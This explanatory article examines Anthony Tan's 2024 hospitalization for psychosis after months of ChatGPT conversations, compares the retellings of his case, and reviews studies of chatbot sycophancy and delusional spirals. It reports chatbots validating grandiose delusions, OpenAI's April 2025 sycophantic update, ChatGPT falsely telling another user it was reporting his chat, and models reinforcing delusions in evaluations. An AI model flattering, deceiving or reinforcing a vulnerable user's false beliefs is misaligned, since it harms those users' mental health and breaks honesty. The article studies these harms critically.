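# Anthony Tan's ChatGPT-linked delusions and hospitalization

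## What Tan says happened and how it was reported

Anthony Tan, an app developer in Toronto, entered a psychiatric ward in December 2024 after months of long conversations with ChatGPT. He stayed about three weeks. In 2025 he described the episode to CBC News and in an essay for Reboot, a publication by and for technologists. He was 26 when the press reported the story. He now campaigns for safer chatbots.

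Tan is a co-founder of Flirtual, a dating app for people who meet in virtual reality. He joined in 2020, two years after his co-founder mocked up a first version, he said in Designisso's 2023 interview *Safe Dating in VR*. He also wrote a master's thesis on how people become attached to AI companions, which is probably a large part of why his case drew notice. In his Reboot essay, *Surviving AI Psychosis*, Tan writes that he should have known more than the average person about the psychological dangers of chatbots, but did not.

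Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, which can include delusions, hallucinations and disorganized thinking. A delusion is a false belief that someone holds firmly despite clear evidence against it. "AI psychosis" is a press term for delusions that arise or worsen during heavy chatbot use. The National Academy of Medicine notes in *What is AI Psychosis?* that it is not a clinical diagnosis. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate.

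### Tan's account

Tan first used ChatGPT to exchange poems, get career advice and help with writing projects. In September 2024 he started discussing philosophy with it. He had followed AI safety since his undergraduate years, when 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, introduced him to the field. He kept thinking about AI alignment, the task of making AI systems follow human values and instructions. As he came to trust ChatGPT, he decided that he could solve this problem with a moral framework that humans and machines could share. He thought that having studied human rights and designed virtual worlds gave him a new angle.

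He wrote many thousands of words on the idea, in ChatGPT and in Google Docs, and thought of it as a moral "theory of everything". In it, humans and advanced AI would treat each other as moral equals, so that they could work together in good faith once superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrived. He describes the theory as a kind of panpsychism, the view that everything is conscious or could be. He writes that ChatGPT validated every connection he made, whether from neuroscience, game theory or indigenous knowledge, and that the sessions left him feeling brilliant, then chosen, and gradually essential to humanity's survival. He mentioned the project to friends, who were supportive, but he held back the details because he wanted to perfect the ideas first, so it seems nobody else saw enough of the theory to argue with it.

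By then, Tan was spending one to two hours a day talking to ChatGPT about alignment. This was heavy use, but Allan Brooks, another Ontario user, spent more than 300 hours in three weeks, according to *Lost in the loop* (Lee, 2025), an article for the Canadian digital-safety programme TELUS Wise. Tan began to think of ChatGPT as a friend and colleague, and looked forward to their nightly discussions.

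During these months the simulation hypothesis began to disturb him. It comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued in 2003 that at least one of three things is very probably true:

- Nearly all civilizations at our stage die out before they can run detailed computer simulations of their ancestors.
- Civilizations that are able to run such simulations almost never do so.
- We are almost certainly living in one.

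Bostrom reasons that if even a few civilizations ran simulations in large numbers, simulated people would vastly outnumber unsimulated people, so anyone who could not tell which kind they were should bet on being simulated. His argument does not establish which of its three propositions is true. Tan's one-line summary, that reality is a simulation nested within other simulations, includes only the third. Tan recalls looking around campus at times and wondering whether the world was real, or whether other people were just part of the simulation.

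In the last days before he was hospitalized, Tan believed that everything was equally conscious, from leaves in the wind to the AI in his web browser. He wept over a burger at lunch and thanked the cow. He picked up bits of plastic and packaging in his room and set them on his bedside table because he wanted to give garbage the status of a person. The buttons in a food-delivery app seemed alive to him and made him laugh and cry. He says much of this was joyful, and he wondered whether he had reached nirvana.

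One evening in December, thoughts of the simulation took over, and Tan felt that the CIA, the Chinese Communist Party and superintelligent AI were watching him. He sent paranoid texts to a few friends and bizarre statements to a group chat, and people called him. His roommate and a friend eventually convinced him to go to the hospital. They called 911, and paramedics came.

His delusions escalated on the ward. He mistook people there for Elon Musk, Donald Trump and people he knew. He believed they were all training for a journey to a space colony, that aliens were observing him, and that he had met the Devil and the Virgin Mary. His room number, A1, led him to believe he was AlphaGo, Google's AI program that plays the board game Go. A robotic therapy cat terrified him because he thought it served Roko's Basilisk, an internet thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who knew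 it might exist but did not help build it. He addressed the elderly patient holding the cat as "Mr. President" and warned him that it was plotting to kill him. Much of this matches the subjects of the chats, though he drew the details of the room number and the cat from the ward.

Others later told Tan that he had not slept for two weeks. After fourteen days, something changed. He is unsure why, but mentions exhaustion and medication as possible causes, and he remembers the change as letting go of a fear of death and "deletion". He began to sleep and left the hospital within a week. He then had nightmares, and computer glitches sometimes gave him flashbacks to the simulation. He credits sleep and medication with restoring his sense of reality, and he later finished his makeup exams and assignments.

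Tan does not present ChatGPT as the only trigger. He had exams coming up and a personal worry, had not slept for a few days, and had taken a 5-milligram cannabis edible to help him sleep. He had also had one similar breakdown before, which he calls less severe but does not describe further. He counts himself among people who were already vulnerable.

### The retellings

Several later versions of the story draw on the CBC interview. The Batch, a newsletter from the online-education company DeepLearning.AI, credits CBC in *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, a short item in its 2025 Halloween issue, *Monsters of AI*. CBC had therefore published by the end of that October. AMI-Quebec, an organisation that supports families affected by mental illness, also credits CBC in its spring 2026 article *AI Psychosis*. The most detailed version is Weird Darkness' *The Chatbot That Convinced People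 It Was Alive — Then Drove Them Mad*, which opens with Tan. The accounts differ in how much detail they give about his use of ChatGPT and what else was happening in his life.

| Account | Use of ChatGPT | Other factors mentioned | Source credited for Tan's story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan | One to two hours a day | Exams, a personal worry, days without sleep, a cannabis edible, an earlier breakdown | His own experience |
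| *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* | No figure | None | CBC News |
| Weird Darkness | "Hours every day" | Days without sleep | None in the passage on him |
| Lee | "Months and months" of long, intense conversations | Loss of sleep, "pre-existing mental health conditions" | None |
| AMI-Quebec | Months of conversations | Days without sleep | CBC News |

The accounts differ most on how Tan came to believe he was living in a simulation. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* says ChatGPT "persuaded" him. Tan describes a more gradual process, in which he brought a project to the chatbot and built a theory with it over months, while a published philosophical argument began to trouble him. He does maintain that the specific content of his delusions came directly from the conversations, so the newsletter had some basis for writing "persuaded". But the word implies that ChatGPT first raised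 the subject of simulation, and Tan never states which of them did. The same item also quotes Tan telling CBC that the chatbot "insidiously crept" into his mind, which fits his essay better.

Readers of the item could also confuse the dates, because Tan's story is followed a few paragraphs later by the update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 for making ChatGPT extremely sycophantic. Tan had entered the hospital four months earlier, so that update did not cause any sycophancy he encountered.

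The retellings either overstate Tan's mental health history or omit it. Lee writes that Tan "was dealing with pre-existing mental health conditions", which implies several current conditions. The essay mentions one earlier breakdown and no condition. Lee may be drawing on something Tan said elsewhere, but cites nothing for it. The other three versions leave his history out, and two of them also place his story beside claims about people with no such history. AMI-Quebec first states that AI models have "even created" psychotic symptoms in people who had never experienced psychosis, then offers Tan as an example of AI psychosis. Weird Darkness follows his story almost at once with people who had "no prior mental health history". A reader of either could easily take Tan for a new-onset case, meaning psychosis in a person with no known earlier episode, which the essay gives good reason to doubt.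 None of the four retellings mentions the exams or the cannabis.

Smaller details also vary. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* and Weird Darkness both report that he stopped eating, but in the essay he eats a burger and tries to order food during the final days. Weird Darkness adds that he blocked his friends' calls because he thought they had turned against him. The essay mentions the calls but not the blocking. AMI-Quebec, which relies on CBC, also reports that he distrusted his friends, so he may well have told the interviewer this and left it out of the essay. AMI-Quebec reports that he needed two weeks to start sleeping regularly again, which is more plausible than two weeks with no sleep at all. It adds that he was back to himself a week later, but doesn't mention the nightmares and flashbacks.

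The five accounts agree on the main points: Tan talked with ChatGPT for months, believed he was in a simulation, had a crisis after days without sleep, and spent about three weeks in hospital. Tan's memory is the only evident source for all of this, so the accounts do not corroborate one another.

### Other men named Anthony

Anthony Cesar Duncan, who tells a similar story on TikTok, is a different person from Tan. The online magazine Tyla describes him as a 32-year-old American. In a video of November 2, 2025, which drew more than 1.3 million views, he described how ChatGPT affirmed his delusions, including that he was a federal agent and a shape-shifting being. According to the Daily Dot's *I accused all my family of being Satanic* (2025), he began using ChatGPT in May 2023 and entered psychiatric care in June 2025, half a year after Tan. He stayed for four days. The two men are easy to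 confuse because they share a first name, both used ChatGPT, and became publicly known within months of each other. A Canadian podcast, Canadaland's *My Chatbot Encouraged my Psychosis* (2026), adds to the risk of confusion because its Anthony is Duncan, not Tan, who is from Toronto.

A third is a former Google engineer called Anthony, the subject of an episode of the documentary podcast Suspicious Minds. In 2012, a decade before ChatGPT, he believed that he was an AI and that his colleagues were experimenting on him. Tan's belief that he was AlphaGo sounds similar, but it dates from his time in a hospital ward in the winter of 2024.

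### What is missing from the public record

No clinician who treated Tan appears to have spoken publicly about his case. Tan says his psychiatrist has seen several cases of AI-induced psychosis, but this is a second-hand remark about other patients. The friends who called him that evening and the roommate who helped him get to the hospital do not give their own versions in these accounts. Reboot's editor vouches for him as a friend in a short introduction.

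OpenAI does not seem to have commented on him either. The company has responded to other complaints, including a lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself. That suit also put extracts from the boy's chats on the public record. None of the accounts mentions a lawsuit by Tan, so there seems to be no court filing with extracts from his chats.

The most serious gap is the text of Tan's ChatGPT conversations, which he does not seem to have published. His essay quotes none of ChatGPT's replies and does not name the version of the model he used. The closest thing to a quoted reply in the retellings is the phrase "profound mission", which Weird Darkness puts in quotation marks without making clear whether the words are ChatGPT's or Tan's. The same article reproduces whole chatbot replies from Allan Brooks's case. Without the text of Tan's conversations, nobody else can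 check whether ChatGPT ever questioned his theory, or what it wrote in the last days before he was hospitalized, when he had stopped sleeping.

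## The case that ChatGPT drove the breakdown

Tan argues that ChatGPT played a "unique, central role" in "exacerbating" his psychosis, which leaves open the possibility that he might have become ill anyway. He also names other factors, including lost sleep and an earlier breakdown.

Tan argues that ChatGPT had been reshaping his sense of reality for months before the exams, the sleepless nights and the cannabis. He says it had become his main intellectual companion and encouraged grandiose thinking "in ways no human would". He also says the content of his delusions (panpsychism, simulation, AI personhood) came directly from the conversations, and he doubts that the breakdown would have been as "all-encompassing or apocalyptic" without them.

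The point about timing is probably the strongest. A few bad nights could explain why Tan broke down on a particular evening in December, but not why he had spent the autumn writing a theory to save humanity. Still, an ambitious theory is not a delusion, and Tan does not say when his became one. The point about content is weaker, because people in psychosis often build delusions out of whatever already occupies them. Some of his beliefs on the ward, such as being a Jedi, also have no obvious link to the theory. Nobody can check how one person would have fared without ChatGPT, so support for his view has to come from other evidence, mainly on how chatbots respond to delusional users and whether their replies change what those users believe.

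### How a chatbot could strengthen a false belief

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. Developers then train it further to make its replies more useful. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people score sample replies, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely.

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Technological folie à deux* that this method also teaches the model some of the raters' biases. People tend to prefer information that supports what they already believe, and validation feels good. A model can therefore learn to agree with users, whether or not they are right, because agreement scores well.

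Within a conversation, a model bases each reply on the earlier messages, including its own. If the last forty messages have treated a moral theory as a breakthrough, a reply that does the same is a natural continuation. The user may take that reply as outside confirmation from a knowledgeable companion and write the next message with more conviction, and the model's next reply then builds on that message. Dohnány and colleagues call this "bidirectional belief amplification". They compare its extreme form to *folie à deux*, in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other.

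To test the idea, they simulated 300 conversations of ten turns each. One copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played a user with some level of paranoia about an incident at work, and another copy played the chatbot. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. This is weak evidence about people, since no people took part. The researchers had also told the chatbot copy to adopt one of six personas, ranging from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive.

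In classic cases of *folie à deux*, a person with psychosis passes delusions to a close companion who does not have it. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) calls the comparison with chatbots "more figurative than accurate" because a chatbot is not insane. This is a fair objection to the name, but it does little to weaken the mechanism, because Dohnány and colleagues already treat a chatbot's "beliefs" as shorthand for a role it plays.

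Careful reasoning may not be enough to protect a user from a chatbot that reinforces false beliefs. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a delusional spiral, a long series of chats in which user and chatbot build up a false belief together. The users in the model are ideal Bayesians, meaning that they revise their beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes, and a sycophantic chatbot can still lead them into a spiral. The model cannot show what happened to Tan, but it gives some reason to doubt another objection. A commenter under his essay found his story hard to believe because anyone with "even a cursory knowledge" of language models should be immune.

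A psychiatric hypothesis from June 2026 adds two other features of chatbots to sycophancy. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, propose that three features combine into an "amplification spiral":

- **Linguistic alignment:** the chatbot picks up the user's wording and sentence structure, which builds rapport.
- **Hyperpersonalized generation:** it produces new material out of the user's own ideas and history, for as long as the user wants to continue.
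- **Sycophancy:** it validates the user's ideas without testing them against reality.

Hyperpersonalized generation fits Tan's account especially well, since he built his theory from his own background and ChatGPT kept helping him extend it. A friend would probably have got tired or changed the subject. Augustin and colleagues caution that although there is separate evidence for each of the three features, nobody has yet shown that they combine in this way. They also write that no reported case has established that AI use caused a delusion.

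### What the chat logs show

The most direct evidence on such conversations comes from chat logs. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Stanford University, draws on 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 users who reported psychological harm. The team defined 28 categories of behaviour and had a language model label every message. In a sample of 560 checks, its labels matched the majority view of human raters 78% of the time.

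The users' messages were labeled delusional in 15.5% of cases. The chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of its messages. Tan describes something similar when he says the sessions left him feeling chosen. Nine of the 19 logs involved new pseudoscientific theories.

The main figure for sycophancy needs more caution. The paper gives it as more than 70% of chatbot messages in one place and more than 80% in another. The category also includes summaries that restate what the user has just said, which good listeners do too. These summaries make up 36.3% of chatbot messages.

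The team recruited participants through a survey, public announcements, word of mouth, journalists, and the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that chatbots have harmed them. It excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions, so the sample is useful for describing what happens in a spiral, but not for estimating how common spirals are. The study also had no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well. If ChatGPT flattered those users just as much, flattery alone could not explain why these 19 participants became deluded.

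A second analysis, *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026), examines who introduces delusional ideas and who keeps them going, using logs from 19 users with 390,447 messages. The two analyses overlap heavily in authors and recruitment methods, so they are not independent. *The Dynamics of Delusion* uses a statistical model in which each delusional message makes later ones more likely, with an effect that fades over time. The table gives the estimates in log-odds, where adding 1 multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 2.7. The half-life is the number of turns until half the effect has faded.

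| Influence | Initial strength | Half-life in turns | Average during the conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A delusional message from the user had a very strong effect on the chatbot's next reply, but the effect faded almost at once. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker but lasted longer. On average, the largest effect was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its own later ones. Users tended to set off sudden increases in delusional content, which the chatbot then sustained. This complicates the usual focus on sycophancy, because a chatbot can keep a delusion going without new flattery, just by staying consistent with its earlier replies. How far this applies to Tan depends partly on whether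 he kept returning to the same long conversations, which he does not say in his essay.

Mehta and colleagues also tested a version of the model in which the chatbot had no influence on the user, and it fitted the logs significantly worse. This counts against the idea that chatbots merely echo delusions that would have developed in the same way without them. It does not rule the idea out, because the test shows only that the chatbot's messages help predict what the user writes next. A chatbot might respond to early hints of a delusion that the labels miss. Its reply would then predict the user's next delusional message without causing it. An experiment could separate these explanations, but it would mean trying to make people delusional, which the researchers rightly consider unethical.

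Individual chat logs can settle some questions that memory cannot. Allan Brooks, the other Ontario user, came to believe that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. He shared his transcript, and Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman of The New York Times found that he had asked for a reality check more than 50 times and that ChatGPT kept reassuring him. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, found that ChatGPT had falsely told Brooks it was reporting the conversation to OpenAI for review. From memory, Brooks could have given the gist of this but hardly the count, and readers would have had to take his word for it.

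The dates might be the most useful part of a log of Tan's chats. They could show whether his messages became delusional before or after he stopped sleeping, which would test the first step of his argument. But even a complete log could not show how he would have fared without ChatGPT.

### Tests of chatbot replies

Researchers can also send the same messages to different chatbots and compare the replies. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses* (2025), probably the Stanford research Tan cites in his essay, did this with messages that included one from a person who believes they are dead. A reply counted as appropriate only if it told the person they were likely alive.

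Shen, Jutla and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, ran a larger test in August 2025. They wrote 79 prompts that expressed psychotic symptoms and 79 ordinary prompts of similar length and style, and sent them all to three versions of ChatGPT. Clinicians rated the 474 replies without knowing which version had produced them. The odds of a less appropriate rating were about 9 times higher for psychotic prompts than for ordinary ones with GPT-5, 14 times higher with the older GPT-4o, and 43 times higher with the free version.

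News stories often give 26 rather than 43 for the free version. Both numbers come from the same experiment, 26 from an analysis of all three versions together and 43 from an analysis of the free version alone. They are odds ratios, so "26 times more likely", as in the headline of PsyPost's *ChatGPT’s free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*, can overstate how much more often bad replies occurred. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* notes that the ranges of uncertainty for the three versions overlap, but GPT-5 did better than the free version when the researchers compared them directly.

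In an exploratory analysis relevant to Tan's case, grandiose prompts were more likely to get inappropriate replies than prompts that expressed other delusions. Grandiosity can look like ordinary ambition, so a chatbot may have more trouble recognising it as a warning sign.

Each prompt in this test stood alone, whereas Tan's conversations went on for months. Jutla told PsyPost that the test may therefore underestimate the problem, since replies tend to get worse in long conversations. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by replaying parts of real conversations from 18 users who had experienced delusions. Each model was given the original text up to a given user message and wrote the next reply, which another model scored. GPT-4-turbo showed delusional behaviour in 32.3% of replies, GPT-4o in about 50%, and GPT-5.4 in 15.6%. These rates are high partly because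 the researchers picked out harmful passages and used a broad category of delusional behaviour, which includes claims by the chatbot to be conscious.

OpenAI's models therefore got worse before they got better. Other companies' models also varied widely, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 64.1%. Models generally did worse with longer conversation histories. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

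Two other tests from the summer of 2026 also found large differences between models. For *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages over 30 days, written as if by a user who was slowly becoming psychotic. Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Sonnet 4 helped build the delusion. GPT-4o recognised the problem late and inconsistently. Newer GPT models recognised it but tried to handle it themselves, without directing the user to enough outside help. Claude Haiku 4.5 treated the user as ill too early, then disengaged.

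*Lost in Delusion* (2026) reports that the choice of model was the strongest predictor of unsafe replies. It also reports that models could identify a user's distress when asked about it directly, but often failed to respond safely when the user expressed that distress as part of a delusion.

These differences help Tan's case in one respect. If some models question a delusion that others help to build, chatbots don't inevitably encourage delusions, and a company's design choices matter. But none of these tests measured whether better replies would have changed what a user believed, because the users' messages came from fixed scripts or old transcripts and could not change in response to a better answer.

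### The April 2025 update and earlier models

Accounts of AI psychosis often mention a GPT-4o update that OpenAI finished rolling out on April 25, 2025 and began to withdraw on April 28. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the small group of users who tried it liked it.

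This is good evidence for the first part of the mechanism because it shows user approval pushing a real product towards agreement. But the update came too late to affect Tan and was gone before Brooks's spiral in May 2025.

Much less is known about sycophancy in the models of late 2024. GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT since May of that year, and OpenAI admits that it had discussed the model's risk of sycophancy "for a while" but had no specific test for it before releasing an update. OpenAI changed the model several times, so later results for GPT-4o may not describe the version available that autumn. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, a study of hospital records, found a high number of cases after GPT-4o's release but states that its design cannot show causation.

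The model Tan used was probably sycophantic to some degree, since the tendency comes from a common training method and he remembers constant validation. The extent is unknown. His argument therefore has to rest on the ordinary sycophancy of the time, which is harder to measure than the April 2025 failure but affected users for much longer.

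## The case that ChatGPT shaped an illness with other causes

Some of Tan's readers doubted that ChatGPT was to blame. One commenter on Reboot pointed to his earlier breakdown, cannabis use and lost sleep, and wrote that such stories always seem to happen "in the regular context of psychosis". Another saw an old illness "with a chatGPT twist". On this view, Tan was likely to become ill at some point anyway, and ChatGPT mostly supplied the subject matter of his delusions.

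Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist in California, takes a more moderate position. In a 2025 post that Dazed reproduces, he reported seeing 12 people hospitalized that year after losing touch with reality "because of AI". But Tan reports that Sakata calls prolonged AI use a trigger of psychosis and not a cause, meaning that it sets off an episode in someone already at risk. An article for physicians on the blog Awesome Capital (2025) quotes Sakata as saying that AI "was not the only thing at play". Some of the patients had recently lost a job, used alcohol or stimulants, or had a mood disorder. Stress, poor sleep and isolation were also common in the days before they got worse.

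### The stress-vulnerability model

Sakata's distinction fits a model of psychosis that Zubin and Spring proposed in 1977, which Hudon and Stip (2025) summarise in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"*. In this model, vulnerability is a lasting susceptibility to psychosis, which can come from genes, early trauma or habits of thought. Psychosis emerges when stress exceeds what a person with that vulnerability can adapt to, so a highly vulnerable person may break down under stress that a less vulnerable person would get through. In Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis*, Taylor, who chairs psychiatry at the University of Michigan's medical centre, lists typical triggers such as a first experience with a strong drug, a breakup or the loss of a job.

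The factors Tan lists fit this model. His earlier breakdown suggests he was vulnerable, and the exams, the personal worry, the sleepless nights and the cannabis edible were all recent stresses. The model also explains why most people who use ChatGPT heavily are not hospitalized.

The evidence for these factors is uneven. Cannabis has a well-documented link with psychosis, but mainly in people who use a lot of it. *Changes in Incident Schizophrenia Diagnoses Associated With Cannabis Use Disorder* reports that cannabis use disorder, a pattern of harmful use that a person struggles to control, was associated with 1.6% of new schizophrenia cases in Ontario in 2006 and 9.6% in 2022. Tan took a single edible because he already couldn't sleep, so the edible cannot explain how his sleeplessness began.

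Lost sleep is a stronger candidate. Hudon and Stip write that it raises vulnerability to psychosis, and Sakata cites research in Slow Boring's *Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they’re probably making it worse* showing that disrupted sleep can aggravate psychosis.

Under this model, ChatGPT could still have contributed. Hudon and Stip treat the chatbot as a new kind of stressor, available around the clock and able to keep a user emotionally aroused. They cite the CBC report on a 26-year-old man with delusions about a simulation, who is evidently Tan, but make no causal claim about him. They propose testing whether heavier chatbot use does more harm to people who already sleep badly or have a history of trauma, which would be a way to measure how much the chatbot contributes.

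### Whether the illness or the chats came first

Karthik Sarma, a psychiatry resident at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), is quoted in UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* calling the link between chatbots and psychosis a "chicken and egg" problem. Heavy chatbot use might be a symptom. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, Sarma describes a patient who takes a lot of showers during manic episodes. The showers are an early sign of the episodes, not their cause. Alternatively, a chatbot might worsen an episode, or bring it on earlier, in someone who would have had one anyway.

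For this reason Sarma prefers the term "AI-associated psychosis". Hudon and Stip keep "AI psychosis" but only as a descriptive label. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, uses Sarma's term and argues that the evidence so far cannot establish that chatbots cause psychosis or even make it worse. Sarma's term is safer but vaguer, because it covers both people whose chatbots fed a delusion for months and people who simply chatted more while ill.

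In one Canadian case, the illness clearly came first. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who believed that online media carried coded messages guiding him on a mission. Doctors diagnosed a first episode of psychosis and started medication before he began spending most evenings alone with an AI chatbot.

According to Awesome Capital, a first episode of psychosis often develops over many months. A slowly emerging illness could therefore also have produced Tan's grand theory and his growing attachment to nightly chats. This weakens his argument that ChatGPT had been changing his sense of reality for months before the other triggers. His account fits both explanations about equally well, and nothing he has published rules out either.

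Tan's sleeplessness is similarly ambiguous, because several nights without sleep can help bring on psychosis but can also be an early symptom of it. The chats, which Tan looked forward to every night, could also have kept him awake. One to two hours of chatting a day leaves time for sleep, but Hudon and Stip suggest that emotionally charged conversations can keep a user too aroused to sleep well. Tan does not say why he stopped sleeping in the days before the crisis, or whether his sleep had been getting worse during the autumn. The sleeplessness continued in the hospital, presumably without the nightly chats, so by then it was probably part of the illness, whatever first caused it.

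The order of events is much clearer in a case from UCSF. In *"You're Not Crazy"*, Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe Ms. A, a 26-year-old woman who took a prescription stimulant and had a history of depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, but no history of psychosis or mania. After 36 hours with little sleep while on call, she started using GPT-4o and asked whether her dead brother had left behind an AI version of himself. The chatbot told her that a full download of his consciousness was impossible, but also that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and that she was not crazy. She stayed up another night with it and entered a psychiatric hospital hours later.

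Ms. A recovered on antipsychotic medication, which her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped. Three months later, back on the stimulant and short of sleep after air travel, she again believed she was in contact with her brother. By then she was using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Pierre and colleagues write that this second set of delusions arose largely without encouragement from ChatGPT, which supports the view that the chatbot's role was coincidental. But they also conclude from the logs that it clearly helped to form the first delusions. They could separate the two episodes because they had her chat logs and clinical history, neither of which is public in Tan's case.

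UCSF (2026) has announced a study with Stanford University that will compare patients' chat logs with their mental health histories and treatment records. Sarma's group is now inviting patients to contribute logs. The comparison could show whether heavy use tends to start before or after symptoms.

### Delusions borrow the themes of their time

Tan's essay cites Sakata's observation that people with psychosis believed in the 1950s that the CIA was watching them, and in the 1990s that their televisions were sending them secret messages. Now a leading delusion is that an AI has chosen them. Pierre and colleagues also note that technological themes have become common in delusions, and suggest that some recent media coverage could reflect a moral panic about a new technology.

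Tan was already interested in AI and virtual worlds, as his thesis and dating app show, so a breakdown without ChatGPT could easily have had the same themes. His delusions also drew on older material, including the CIA, the Devil and the Virgin Mary. This is the best answer to his point that the delusions came directly from the conversations.

Still, the source of a delusion's content is weak evidence of its cause. Unlike a television, a chatbot can respond to a person's particular theory and help extend it. Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, adds that people discount a drinking friend who calls them a genius, but may believe the same praise from a seemingly rational machine. The comparison with earlier technologies explains why Tan believed he was AlphaGo in particular, but it does not show that he would have been as ill without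 the chats.

### How many users would become ill by coincidence

ChatGPT has so many users that some will develop psychosis while using it, whether or not it has any effect on them. Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019), in *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, combined studies of adults aged 18 to 64 and estimated 26.6 new cases of psychotic disorder per 100,000 people a year. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, put ChatGPT's audience at more than 800 million weekly users. If those users became ill at the average rate, the expected number of new cases would be:

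800,000,000 × 26.6 ÷ 100,000 = 212,800 a year, or about 4,100 a week.

The estimate by Jongsma and colleagues has an uncertainty range of 22.0 to 31.7 per 100,000, which gives 176,000 to 253,600 cases a year. ChatGPT had fewer users when Tan became ill, but every 100 million users would still account for about 26,600 cases a year.

The real number could lie well outside that range, because most of the studies took place in Europe and rates varied greatly between places. Rates also vary with age. University of Ottawa's *More Ontarians are being diagnosed with psychosis* reports that new diagnoses among Ontarians aged 14 to 20 rose from 62.5 to 99.7 per 100,000. HealthDay's *Incidence of Psychotic Disorders Higher in More Recent Birth Cohorts* (2026) dates that rise to between 1997 and 2023, so most of it came before ChatGPT. Rates at ages 21 to 50 were stable or fell.

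Most of these coincidental cases would involve people who use ChatGPT for recipes or homework. If one user in a hundred talked to it as much as Tan did, and such use had no connection with psychosis, about 2,100 heavy users a year would still develop psychosis for the first time. That is far more than the number of published cases, even without counting relapses.

One would therefore expect a few dozen striking stories even if chatbots were harmless. But the same calculation does not show that they are. If ChatGPT raised its users' risk by a tenth, it would cause about 21,000 extra cases a year, and individual stories would look much the same.

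### OpenAI's estimate of 0.07%

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of users active in a given week show "possible signs of mental ...". Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* cites this estimate alongside a figure of 800 million weekly users. That implies about 560,000 people a week, more than 130 times the 4,100 new cases expected by coincidence.

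The two figures count different things, so the difference between them doesn't measure harm caused by ChatGPT. The incidence rate counts people who receive a first diagnosis, while OpenAI counts everyone whose messages show possible signs that week. OpenAI's figure also includes mania, as well as people who have been ill for years and may be counted again the next week.

Many of those users may not be ill. OpenAI says it has to accept some false positives to catch enough real cases, and compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. If such a test caught every real case but wrongly flagged 1% of healthy people, it would flag about 100 healthy people for each sick one. OpenAI says its estimate is initial and may change materially.

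Even a perfect count would not show whether ChatGPT caused users' illnesses, because OpenAI does not compare users with similar people who don't use ChatGPT, or with the same users before they started. The estimate does show that a very large number of possibly ill people talk to ChatGPT every week, so the quality of its replies matters whatever made them ill.

### Evidence from clinics and conversations

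*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (October 2026) gives more direct evidence about patients. Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee searched the notes of 215,712 mental health patients from December 2022 to April 2026 for words related to AI. They then read the notes of the matching patients who had a diagnosed psychotic disorder. In 28 cases, the notes described chatbot use that made psychosis worse. Seventeen of these patients (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 18% of patients with psychosis who had used AI in neutral ways, such as looking up recipes.

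Most of these patients had a psychiatric history, so the 61% figure is weaker evidence than it seems that chatbots can make healthy people psychotic. Sixteen of the 28 had been in a psychiatric hospital before, so at least five of those with a first psychotic episode must have had an earlier stay. Twenty-four had received outpatient treatment. The researchers classified the chatbot as an "amplifier" of existing symptoms in 18 cases and as a "catalyst" of new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. This supports Sakata's position fairly well, although the researchers warn that nobody has clinically validated these categories. The classifications also depended on what clinicians chose to write down.

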